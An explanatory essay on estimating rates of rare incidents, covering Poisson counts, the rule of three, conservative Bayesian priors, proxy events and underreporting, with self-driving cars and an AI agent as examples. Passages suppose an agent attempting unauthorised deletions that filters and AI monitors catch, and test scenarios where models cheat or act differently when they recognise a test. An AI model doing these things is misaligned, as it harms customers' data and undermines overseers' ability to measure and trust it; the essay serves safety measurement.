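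A prior also lets us calculate the probability that the rate fell after the update. If we give each month's rate a flat prior, so that every value is equally plausible and the two months are unrelated, the probability that the rate fell is 94%, and the probability that it fell by 60% or more, as the announcement would imply, is 44%. The 94% is higher than the p-value of 0.18 might suggest, because a p-value is not the probability that nothing changed. It also depends on the flat prior, which treats enormous changes between months as ordinary. The sceptic, who expects updates to make little difference, would put it lower.

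### No incidents at all

If no incidents are logged in a month, the estimate n / E is zero, which is not credible. An agent with a true rate of 1 incident per million tasks will have no incidents in a month of a million tasks 37% of the time.

The upper limit is still informative. The probability of no incidents is e^(−λE), so the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this equals 0.05:

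e^(−λE) = 0.05, so λE = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and λ ≈ 3 / E

This is the rule of three. A clean million tasks supports the claim that the rate is below 3 per million. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7. (The figure of 3.69 mentioned earlier is larger because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for an error at the top.)

Garwood's table extends the rule to small counts. The 95% upper limit is 4.74 for one incident, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. The company therefore needs 3 million tasks without an incident, or 4.74 million with one, to show that its rate is below 1 per million. It should fix the length of the trial beforehand, because extending the trial after every incident would give it several chances to pass.

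Littlewood and Strigini ask what a clean record implies about the future. With a flat prior, the posterior after a clean exposure E has density E e^(−Eλ). Averaging the chance of a clean further exposure t over this posterior gives

E / (E + t)

When t equals E, this is one half. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is rather unrealistic, but the result is a useful guide to how little confidence a clean record justifies on its own. After a million tasks without an incident, the company has an even chance of completing the next million without one, and a 9% chance of completing the next ten million without one.

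### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. They asked how far the cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles.

The lowest mileage estimate assumes that the cars cause no deaths. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial with probability R of no failure, so n miles without a failure give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n. For rare failures this is the rule of three again, and dividing 3.00 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so the corresponding distances are 3.9 million miles for reported injuries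 and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

Real cars will have fatal accidents, and then the distances grow quickly. To estimate a rate to within 20%, an analyst needs about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, events, whatever the events are. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. (The company's agent, at 4 incidents a month, would take two years to reach 96.)

Showing that the cars are *better* than people is harder still if they are only a little better. If their true fatality rate is 20% below the human one, a test at the 5% level has a 50% chance of showing that they are better after 5 billion miles. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. If their rate is only 5% lower, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

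Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human rate as a known constant. The rate is an estimate, and it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called it silly to say that a fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test drives can justify letting a new kind of car onto the roads in large numbers, a decision that is made before 100,000 of them are driving.

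I think both are right about their own question, and incident monitoring mostly concerns Jones's.

Once a system is in wide use, its exposure can grow very fast. Self-driving fleets, whose crash record is discussed later, have driven far more miles since 2016 than they had before. Software exposure can be larger still. Showing that an agent takes some catastrophic action less than once per billion tasks requires 3 billion tasks without an incident. That would take 250 years at a million tasks a month, but only three days for a service with a billion conversations a day, provided its log caught every incident. This evidence arrives only after release, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release the system.

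### Rates too low to test

Engineers had met the same problem decades earlier with aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical equipment to occur less than once per billion flight hours, and manufacturers were increasingly using software to control that equipment. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met such a target.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use "ultrareliable" to mean a failure rate below one per 10 million hours. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or an average of one failure per 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

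One possible alternative is to extrapolate from the testing process. Failures become rarer as programmers find and fix bugs, and a model of this trend might predict the rate after the last fix. Butler and Finelli try this on data from an earlier experiment. Between the removal of the first bug and the sixth, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But bugs that rarely cause failures are rarely found, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

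Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the test data of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. Raising this estimate to 1,054 units took another 90 failures and 68,000 units of running time. They add that any fix may introduce a new fault, so confidence in the latest version has to come largely from the time since the last fix.

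Redundancy is another possible solution. Three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, coincident failures were much more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. A company that uses one AI model to check another's actions also faces the question of whether the two fail independently.

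Testing can reveal that versions often fail together, but it can't show that they do so rarely enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts, a hundred years of testing would probably not produce one such failure.

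A strong prior doesn't remove the difficulty either. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. A system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving the next million hours. One gamma prior that leads to this conclusion already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began, so the test added only 4.2 percentage points.

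Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that what an assessor can claim about software depends on the system and the available evidence, both of which change. They reject some people's reading of these papers as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is credible. Faster computers, for example, have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt about such a test is now whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that checks the answers would detect a wrong one, rather than how many hours the test runs. Littlewood and Strigini still stand by the papers' basic message that some requirements lie beyond what anyone can demonstrate before a system goes into use.

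### Starting from the worst prior

Because the estimate depends so much on the prior, the assessor should be able to defend it. A gamma prior requires more detail than the assessor may be able to justify. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a failure rate is below some target, but none for choosing the exact shape of the distribution above and below that target. With few or no failures in the data, that arbitrary shape can largely determine the estimate.

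*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part that the engineer can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a group that includes Strigini, apply it to Kalra and Paddock's problem in four steps:

1. The assessor states a partial belief: with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also sets a floor below which the rate cannot go, because tyres and engines fail even when the software is perfect.
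2. The assessor names the claim to be tested, such as "the fatality rate is at most p", where p is higher than ε.
3. Infinitely many priors fit the partial belief. Among them, the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the data.
4. The assessor reports that lowest confidence, or works out how many miles would bring it up to the required level.

When there have been no failures, the worst prior is easy to picture. It has just two points. The probability θ sits exactly at the goal ε, the worst rate that still meets it, and the remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. A car with a rate just above p makes the claim false, but only barely, so clean miles take as long as possible to rule it out. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the claim are

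θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

The first factor is the odds before driving, and the second is the contribution of the miles.

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε, the goal for the cars, to one hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The formula gives the other rows of this table.

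| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The figure in the 50% row is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, although "95% confidence" means different things in the two calculations. The 90% row requires far fewer miles because the assessor started out 90% confident. Odds of 9 to 1 only have to rise to 19 to 1, and 69 million clean miles multiply the odds by about 2.1. For an assessor who started at even odds, the same miles would raise confidence from 50% to 68%.

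The method also never supports a claim stronger than the goal ε, however far the cars drive without a fatality, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. A fatality sharply increases the mileage needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one fatality, the 90% assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles, while an assessor with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion. After a fatality, the worst prior puts the 90% at the floor, where the cars are practically perfect. Such cars would hardly ever have a fatal accident, so the accident is strong evidence against the 90% belief that would otherwise have helped support the claim.

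No single prior is the worst for every purpose. A prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound may give too low an expected failure rate, so the assessor has to find the worst prior again for each new question. If the car or the city changes, the method needs a further extension, which belongs in the discussion of reusing old records.

This method avoids the hidden assumptions that come with choosing a curve for convenience, but the assessor still has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems that are separate from the machine-learning parts. A mechanism that only brings the car to a safe stop may be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, and the track record of similar mechanisms gives some idea of how often such verification has been right. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao,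 Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes justifying strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars as an unsolved problem. Strigini's 2025 post similarly says that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that people could have before it.

The company with the AI agent could try the same approach. Suppose it adds a simple permission check, separate from the model, that blocks unauthorised deletions and exposures, and its engineers are 80% sure that the check keeps the rate below 0.1 per million tasks. They would need 1.7 million clean tasks, instead of 3 million, to be 95% confident of a rate below 1 per million. An outside auditor who is only 50% sure that the check works that well would need 3.3 million. The engineers and the auditor both accept the log, so they would have to examine the check to settle their disagreement.

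## Using minor events and test failures in place of rare serious incidents

Serious incidents are too rare to wait for, so monitors usually count something that happens more often. A developer may count the dangerous actions a filter blocked, a car company may count minor collisions, and a testing firm may count failures on a fixed set of tasks. To infer anything about serious incidents from these counts, each needs to know how often the frequent event leads to the rare one.

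### The escalation model

The relation is a simple product:

**serious-incident rate = minor-event rate × chance of escalation**

The chance of escalation is the share of minor events that become serious incidents. If every serious incident starts as one of the minor events being counted, then by definition the rate of serious incidents equals the rate of minor events times the chance of escalation. Anyone who monitors only the rate of minor events is assuming that the chance of escalation stays constant.

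In the running example, the model behind the company's agent attempts 100 unauthorised deletions or exposures per million tasks, and ten get past the filter. Suppose one of those ten, on average, destroys data the customer can't recover. The company then starts making backups half as often, and the average rises to two of the ten.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 100 | 100 |
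| Attempts that get past the filter | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt destroys data for good | 1% | 2% |
| Serious incidents per month | 1 | 2 |

A monitor that counts attempts, or one that counts everything past the filter, will never detect this change, however long it runs. Counting the serious incidents themselves would eventually reveal it, but the coin-toss test from the previous section would need about 23 months of data on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

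A fall in the rate of minor events can also mislead, because serious incidents may fall much less. Suppose 90 of the 100 attempts are clumsy errors that together cause 0.1 serious incidents a month, while the other ten cause 0.9. An update that removes half of the clumsy errors cuts attempts by 45% but serious incidents by only 5%.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the chance that a system fails, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the average size of the harm. The second factor depends on how much the system does without a person checking, so a company can raise it by dropping an approval step, even if the model stays the same. If harm follows whenever a faulty output takes effect, the second factor is the chance that nobody stops the output in time, which a company can measure.

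Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They calculate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. This assumes that oversight lowers the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, and both probabilities are illustrative guesses.

### Disengagements

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of this kind of substitution. Companies first test their cars with a safety driver on board, and California requires them to report disengagements, which occur when control passes from the software to the driver. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved there in 2019 as 76 per million miles, down from 195 in 2016, so even the best test fleet produces many disengagements.

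Google and Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and found that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. If that fraction held for all 76 disengagements per million miles, there would be about 15 collisions per million miles without a driver.

Waymo's later driverless record allows a rough check of the forecast. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers that record up to the end of 2024. In about 50 million miles, Waymo reported 372 crashes of any severity, or 7.4 per million miles. Of these, 64, or 1.3 per million miles, were bad enough that a reasonable person might have called the police. The forecast was too high by a factor of two or twelve, depending on what counts as a collision. It's impossible to say how much of the error came from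 the escalation chance, because the cars had probably improved since 2019 and the one-in-five figure covers only takeovers that the driver started.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator at all, mainly because it measures the driver along with the car. Drivers take over needlessly when they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, or when the ride is merely uncomfortable. Some dangerous situations, meanwhile, go unnoticed by both car and driver and pass off harmlessly by luck. In symbols of a sort:

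disengagements = hazards × chance that the car or driver notices + needless takeovers

A car's disengagement rate can halve without any change to the car. In a hypothetical example, a car meets 40 hazards per million miles. At first, the car or its driver notices 90% of them, and the driver also takes over needlessly 60 times, which makes 96 disengagements. A year later, the driver has come to trust the car. Needless takeovers have dropped to 20 and the share of hazards noticed to 70%, so there are 48 disengagements, but unnoticed hazards have tripled from 4 to 12.

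A real improvement in the car can have the same side effect. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to pay less attention as the software gets better, and to be slower to believe that they need to act. They also worry that a company judged on disengagements has an incentive to reduce disengagements rather than danger.

Bloomfield and colleagues list other influences on disengagement counts that the California records leave out. Highway miles produce fewer disengagements than miles on crowded streets, and the records don't distinguish between them. Engineers can change the threshold at which the software hands over control. Some manufacturers leave out manual takeovers that they consider unnecessary in hindsight, while others report them. A company could correct for some of this with its full test logs, but an outsider could not.

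Disengagements tend to fall over the years, but an individual update can make a car worse. Even with clean data, a forecast based on the trend (a later section covers such models) won't reflect the change until failures start to occur. Zhao and colleagues still consider the data useful because many disengagements are genuine near misses that engineers can learn from, and the trend helps with planning further tests.

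### From bumps to deaths

Once self-driving cars operate without a safety driver, their most frequent safety event is a minor crash. Until June 2025, US rules required operators to report any physical contact, however slight. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024 and judged that 22% were possibly worth reporting to the police.

The share of reported crashes possibly worth reporting to the police fell from about 30% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Total reported crashes rose 62%, from 224 to 362, while the number possibly worth reporting to the police fell from 67 to 61, so anyone using the total as a proxy for more serious crashes would have got the direction wrong. The share fell partly because Cruise, whose crashes were about twice as likely as Waymo's to reach the police threshold, stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

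Waymo (2026) published its latest comparison with human drivers in September. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June. The counts below are calculated from the company's published crash rates and the number of crashes it says were avoided relative to a human benchmark. For example, "55 fewer" serious-injury crashes, a 95% reduction, means that 58 were expected and 3 happened. The intervals use Garwood's method and treat the benchmark as exact.

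| Crashes involving | Waymo's count | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance, although the intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

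Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by judging whether each Waymo crash would have been reported to the police. For driverless miles up to 2024, they found 1.28 possibly police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The judgements are subjective, but they come from outside Waymo and lead to a similar answer.

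The two ratios differ because a Waymo crash is less likely to hurt someone. About 22% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes caused a known injury, compared with 37% of human drivers' crashes. One reason is that driverless cars are often empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes, 31 had nobody inside.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured how much empty cars lower the share of driverless crashes that injure someone, using data from all US operators. Among crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, a towed vehicle or a deployed airbag, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board,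 and that crashes with a deployed airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Jang also found that towing, a common sign of a severe crash, does not reliably indicate severity for these fleets. Operators have a car towed when it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes a tow truck took away only the self-driving car, and in 159 it took away the other party's vehicle.

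Estimating Waymo's serious crashes from its injury crashes, using the rate for human drivers, would have given too high a number. In the human benchmark, 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. Applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, that share predicts about ten serious crashes, but there were three. The chance of a count that low would be less than 1% if Waymo's injury crashes were as likely to be serious as the benchmark's. The types of crash probably explain much of the difference. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the benchmark's, and Waymo's car is usually the one that gets hit. The same method could underestimate serious incidents for a system with a few unusual and violent failures.

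Deaths are even harder to compare. Waymo does not compare them separately because it has driven too few miles to show a statistically significant difference. In data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in the same areas were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. There were none, but human drivers covering the same distance would also have had none a third of the time.

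A fleet with the human rate would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Any fatal crashes Waymo had are among the three in the last row of the table, unless it is still waiting for a police report. If none of the three was fatal, that would be strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, since a fleet with the human rate would have no fatal crashes only 0.25% of the time. The evidence would be weak if all three were fatal, because such a fleet would have three or fewer 15% of the time. Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths.

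Simulated crashes can also stand in for rare serious incidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crashes that kill people now, but it includes none of the kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

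### Near misses and flags from AI agents

The closest equivalent of a minor crash for an AI agent is a near miss, meaning a harmful action that a safeguard stops. Companies can collect these cheaply, but a drop in near misses can look like an improvement when incidents are rising. If an agent attempts 100 harmful actions a month and a filter stops 90% of them, the log contains 90 near misses and ten incidents. If the filter later stops only 80%, near misses fall to 80 while incidents double to 20.

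To interpret the number of blocks, the company needs to know what share of harmful actions the filter stops. It can measure this by feeding the filter known harmful actions in a closed test environment. The result will be accurate only if the test actions resemble the harmful actions the agent attempts in real use.

Many companies also have an automated monitor, often a second AI model, which reads records of an agent's work and flags suspicious cases. Suppose it flags 80% of the 100 attempts and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the other tasks. At a million tasks a month, that makes 80 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. If attempts double, the total rises by about 7%, from 1,080 to 1,160. A small change in the monitor's instructions could easily have as large an effect.

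The flags become much more useful once people review some of them. If reviewers check a random half each month, they should find about 40 real attempts before the change and 80 after it, which is an easy difference to detect. The review still doesn't show how many attempts would have done serious damage, and that number varies with the permissions customers give the agent.

### Failure rates on fixed tests

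Tests avoid several of these problems because the tester decides what the system has to do. For example, a testing firm could run four AI models as agents through the same 25 scenarios and record how often each one cheats. The first might cheat in 1% of runs, the second in 4%, the third in 8% and the fourth in 60%.

In such a test, the exposure is known and every model faces the same tasks, so a gap between 1% and 60% can't come from differences in task mix or reluctance to report, as it could in public incident data. The tester can also run a new version on the day it comes out, and cheating is common enough in these scenarios that a modest number of runs gives a usable estimate.

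The drawback is that the scenarios replace the customers' own mix of work. If each of the 25 scenarios counts equally, a model could reach 4% by cheating in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating in 4% of the runs of every scenario. A customer whose work never resembles the one bad scenario would encounter cheating only from the second model. More runs of the same scenarios would make the average more precise but would not help this customer, who needs the results for each scenario.

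Large gaps between models are more likely than small ones to hold across different mixes of work. A model that averages 60% must cheat at least sometimes in 15 or more of the 25 scenarios, so few mixes would make it look better than a model that averages 1%. But the order of two models that average 4% and 8% could easily reverse for a particular customer.

These percentages also don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use. Testers who want to see cheating will choose situations that encourage it, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The firm's test counts cheating rather than damage, so forecasting serious incidents again requires an estimate of the chance that cheating escalates into one.

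### Extrapolating to very rare behaviour

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in any test of practical size, yet will appear when a model answers a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate it from a small sample. They don't wait for the behaviour to occur. For each test query they estimate the probability p that the model's answer would show it, even when p is tiny. The forecast then takes three steps:

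1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the values so that the extremes are easier to compare.
2. Look at the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each one. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that these points will lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score there is the forecast for the worst query.

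In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 test queries has a probability p of about 1 in 3,000 of producing a harmful answer, so −ln p is 8. Sampling one answer per query would probably turn up nothing harmful. If the fitted line implies that −ln p for the worst query halves with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 1 for the worst of a million queries, which gives a p of 0.37.

The result depends on the slope, which the analyst has to estimate from a handful of extreme queries. If −ln p fell by 30% instead of by half with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of a million queries would have a p of only 0.06.

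Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict behaviour such as help with dangerous chemistry across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. However, this assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and real users may send things that no tester thought of. If one query in 100,000 contains an unusual trigger that almost always produces the behaviour, a million real queries would include about ten of them. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of including none, and the trigger's existence would then not be evident from the test's highest scores.

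The incident rate is the average of p over all the queries users send, so a monitor needs to know about more than the worst one. The fitted line can help here too, because it gives the expected number of queries above any high value of p.

### Where the escalation chance comes from

All these methods need some way to get from the frequent event to the serious one, and the obvious way is to look at past serious incidents. Suppose an analyst has M minor events and S serious incidents from exposure E, and estimates the chance of escalation as S / M. The estimated rate of serious incidents is then

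(M / E) × (S / M) = S / E

The number of minor events cancels out of the estimate, so the result depends only on the few serious incidents that prompted the search for a proxy, even if the analyst has counted thousands of minor ones.

The proxy helps only if the escalation chance is estimated from other data, such as an older record. If the company has seen 24 serious incidents and 2,400 attempts in the past two years, it can multiply this month's attempts by 1% to estimate the number of serious incidents. This estimate has a typical error of about 23%, compared with 100% for a count of serious incidents that averages one a month. The improvement depends on the escalation chance having stayed the same. To check that, the company would have to wait for more serious incidents, and in the example with the backups it needed almost two years of them after the change.

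Even with Waymo's enormous mileage, the chance that an injury crash will be serious is hard to estimate precisely. Three of its 183 injury crashes were serious, which gives an estimate of 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 4.7%. Human crash records would give a much more precise estimate, but it would apply to human drivers.

Engineers can learn more by splitting escalation into stages and testing each one with simulated failures. For example, a company could submit 1,000 forbidden actions to its filter and separately try to restore 1,000 deleted files from backup. If the filter misses 10% and restoration fails for 10%, the company can estimate a 1% chance of permanent loss without anyone losing data.

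But multiplying the two figures assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of the agent's attempts involve an unusual type of file, which the filter misses half the time and the backup fails to restore half the time. Each test could still show an overall failure rate of 10%, but the company would average 2.8 serious incidents a month instead of the one it expected.

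## Turning recorded incidents into rates: exposure, detection and reporting

The estimates so far assumed that the company's log was complete. But an agent can delete a customer's files without anyone noticing, and a customer who does notice may never complain. The company then needs to know how many incidents are missing from the log, and it can't work this out from the counts alone.

### Why the counts don't reveal what is missing

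Let μ be the expected number of incidents that happen in a month, recorded or not, so that μ = E × λ. Each incident enters the log with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that k incidents enter the log while j escape it is the Poisson probability of k + j incidents, multiplied by the chance that the log catches exactly k of them:

e^(−μ) μ^(k+j) / (k+j)! × (k+j)! / (k! j!) × r^k (1 − r)^j

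The two factors of (k+j)! cancel, and the rest splits into two parts:

[e^(−rμ) (rμ)^k / k!] × [e^(−(1−r)μ) ((1−r)μ)^j / j!]

The left-hand factor is the Poisson formula for recorded incidents, with mean rμ (the m of the observation equation), and the right-hand factor is the Poisson formula for missed incidents, with mean (1 − r)μ. Statisticians call this result thinning. Because the two factors are multiplied, the two counts are independent. For a given r and μ, a month with unusually few recorded incidents is therefore no evidence that the company missed more or fewer than usual.

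The fall from 10 recorded incidents to 4 could therefore have very different causes:

| Explanation | Incidents per million tasks, before and after | Share recorded, before and after | Expected log, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | 12.5, then 5 | 80%, then 80% | 10, then 4 |
| The monitoring got worse | 12.5, then 12.5 | 80%, then 32% | 10, then 4 |
| Both got worse | 12.5, then 20 | 80%, then 20% | 10, then 4 |

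Any log, however long, is equally probable under all three of these explanations. Comparing the variance of the counts with their mean doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because the variance equals the mean under each one.

A reporting probability, r, that stays constant causes much less error. If the log catches 80% of incidents both before and after the update, r cancels from the ratio of the two counts, and the ratio is a fair estimate of the change in the true rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods rather than estimate absolute levels. But r is unlikely to stay constant at a company that keeps improving its monitoring.

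Reporting is also selective. If conspicuous incidents have a 90% chance of being logged and subtle ones 10%, the logged total is still a Poisson count, but an update that halves the number of subtle incidents will hardly change it. When one well-publicised failure prompts other people to report incidents, the reports are no longer independent and the Poisson formula fails. The next section covers this problem along with clustered incidents.

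### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If each step lets through 80% of the incidents that reach it, 26% of incidents end up in the database. Raising one step to 95% would increase the recorded count by 19% with no change in the AI systems.

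Some incidents are far more likely than others to be detected and reported. When an American chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange may go viral and the company may issue a statement. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may do more damage, yet its operator could replace it years later without anyone having identified the problem.

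A company watching its own system avoids most of these steps, but its monitors still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The analysis leaves out any incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed, so the monitors probably caught less than 61.7% of all incidents.

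### Choosing what to divide by

The unit used to measure exposure can determine whether an incident rate appears to rise or fall. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gains users, and each user talks to it more often.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Users | 10 million | 15 million | +50% |
| Conversations | 200 million | 600 million | +200% |
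| Incidents per million users | 10 | 13.3 | +33% |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.5 | 0.33 | −33% |

Both rates are correct. The rate per user, which rose, is the relevant one for a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to have a bad experience this year. To find out whether the chatbot handles conversations better, a developer needs the rate per conversation, which fell.

For agents, the same thing happens when tasks get longer. If the average task grows from 10 actions to 30 while incidents per million tasks double, incidents per million actions fall by a third. The best unit for judging quality is usually the one closest to the occasions on which the failure can happen. For unauthorised deletions, that might be the number of actions that touch customers' files. (Even then, the rate can move because the actions themselves have become harder, as with any change in task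 mix.)

The exposure must also cover the same systems, places and dates as the incidents. Dividing the number of incidents worldwide by the number of American users gives a figure that rises whenever the product expands abroad.

### A method for rough data

Outsiders rarely have either number. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to make comparisons anyway. The analyst starts with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period. In the chatbot case, S is conversations between US users and chatbots, O is the user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, R is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and T is a calendar year.

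The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the strongest evidence available:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings
2. a combination of partial sources and proxies
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate at all, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree

The weakest of the estimates sets the confidence in the result. Finally, the analyst combines the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure:

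| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too close to flat, the case is unclassifiable. The labels don't describe the absolute amount of harm, so a "mitigating" problem can still hurt more people every year, as the chatbot case did by their estimates.

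The 58.6% weight for "mitigating" in that case came from a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The other weights were 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The simulation drew the four estimates independently, which doesn't suit this case because the team calculated harm from exposure. An error in exposure therefore cancels out of the rate. The remaining uncertainty is in the assumed share of bad responses, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If many people stayed on older models, or the newer ones did worse with real users than in OpenAI's tests, the rate fell by less than assumed.

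The data on self-driving cars are better. Federal records contain 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.5, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. The team had to estimate the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's, using the average of two figures for Waymo's share of all miles, 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68% alone would give about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate. However, in June 2025 operators stopped having to report every slight contact, which would have lowered the number of reports even if the cars had stayed the same.

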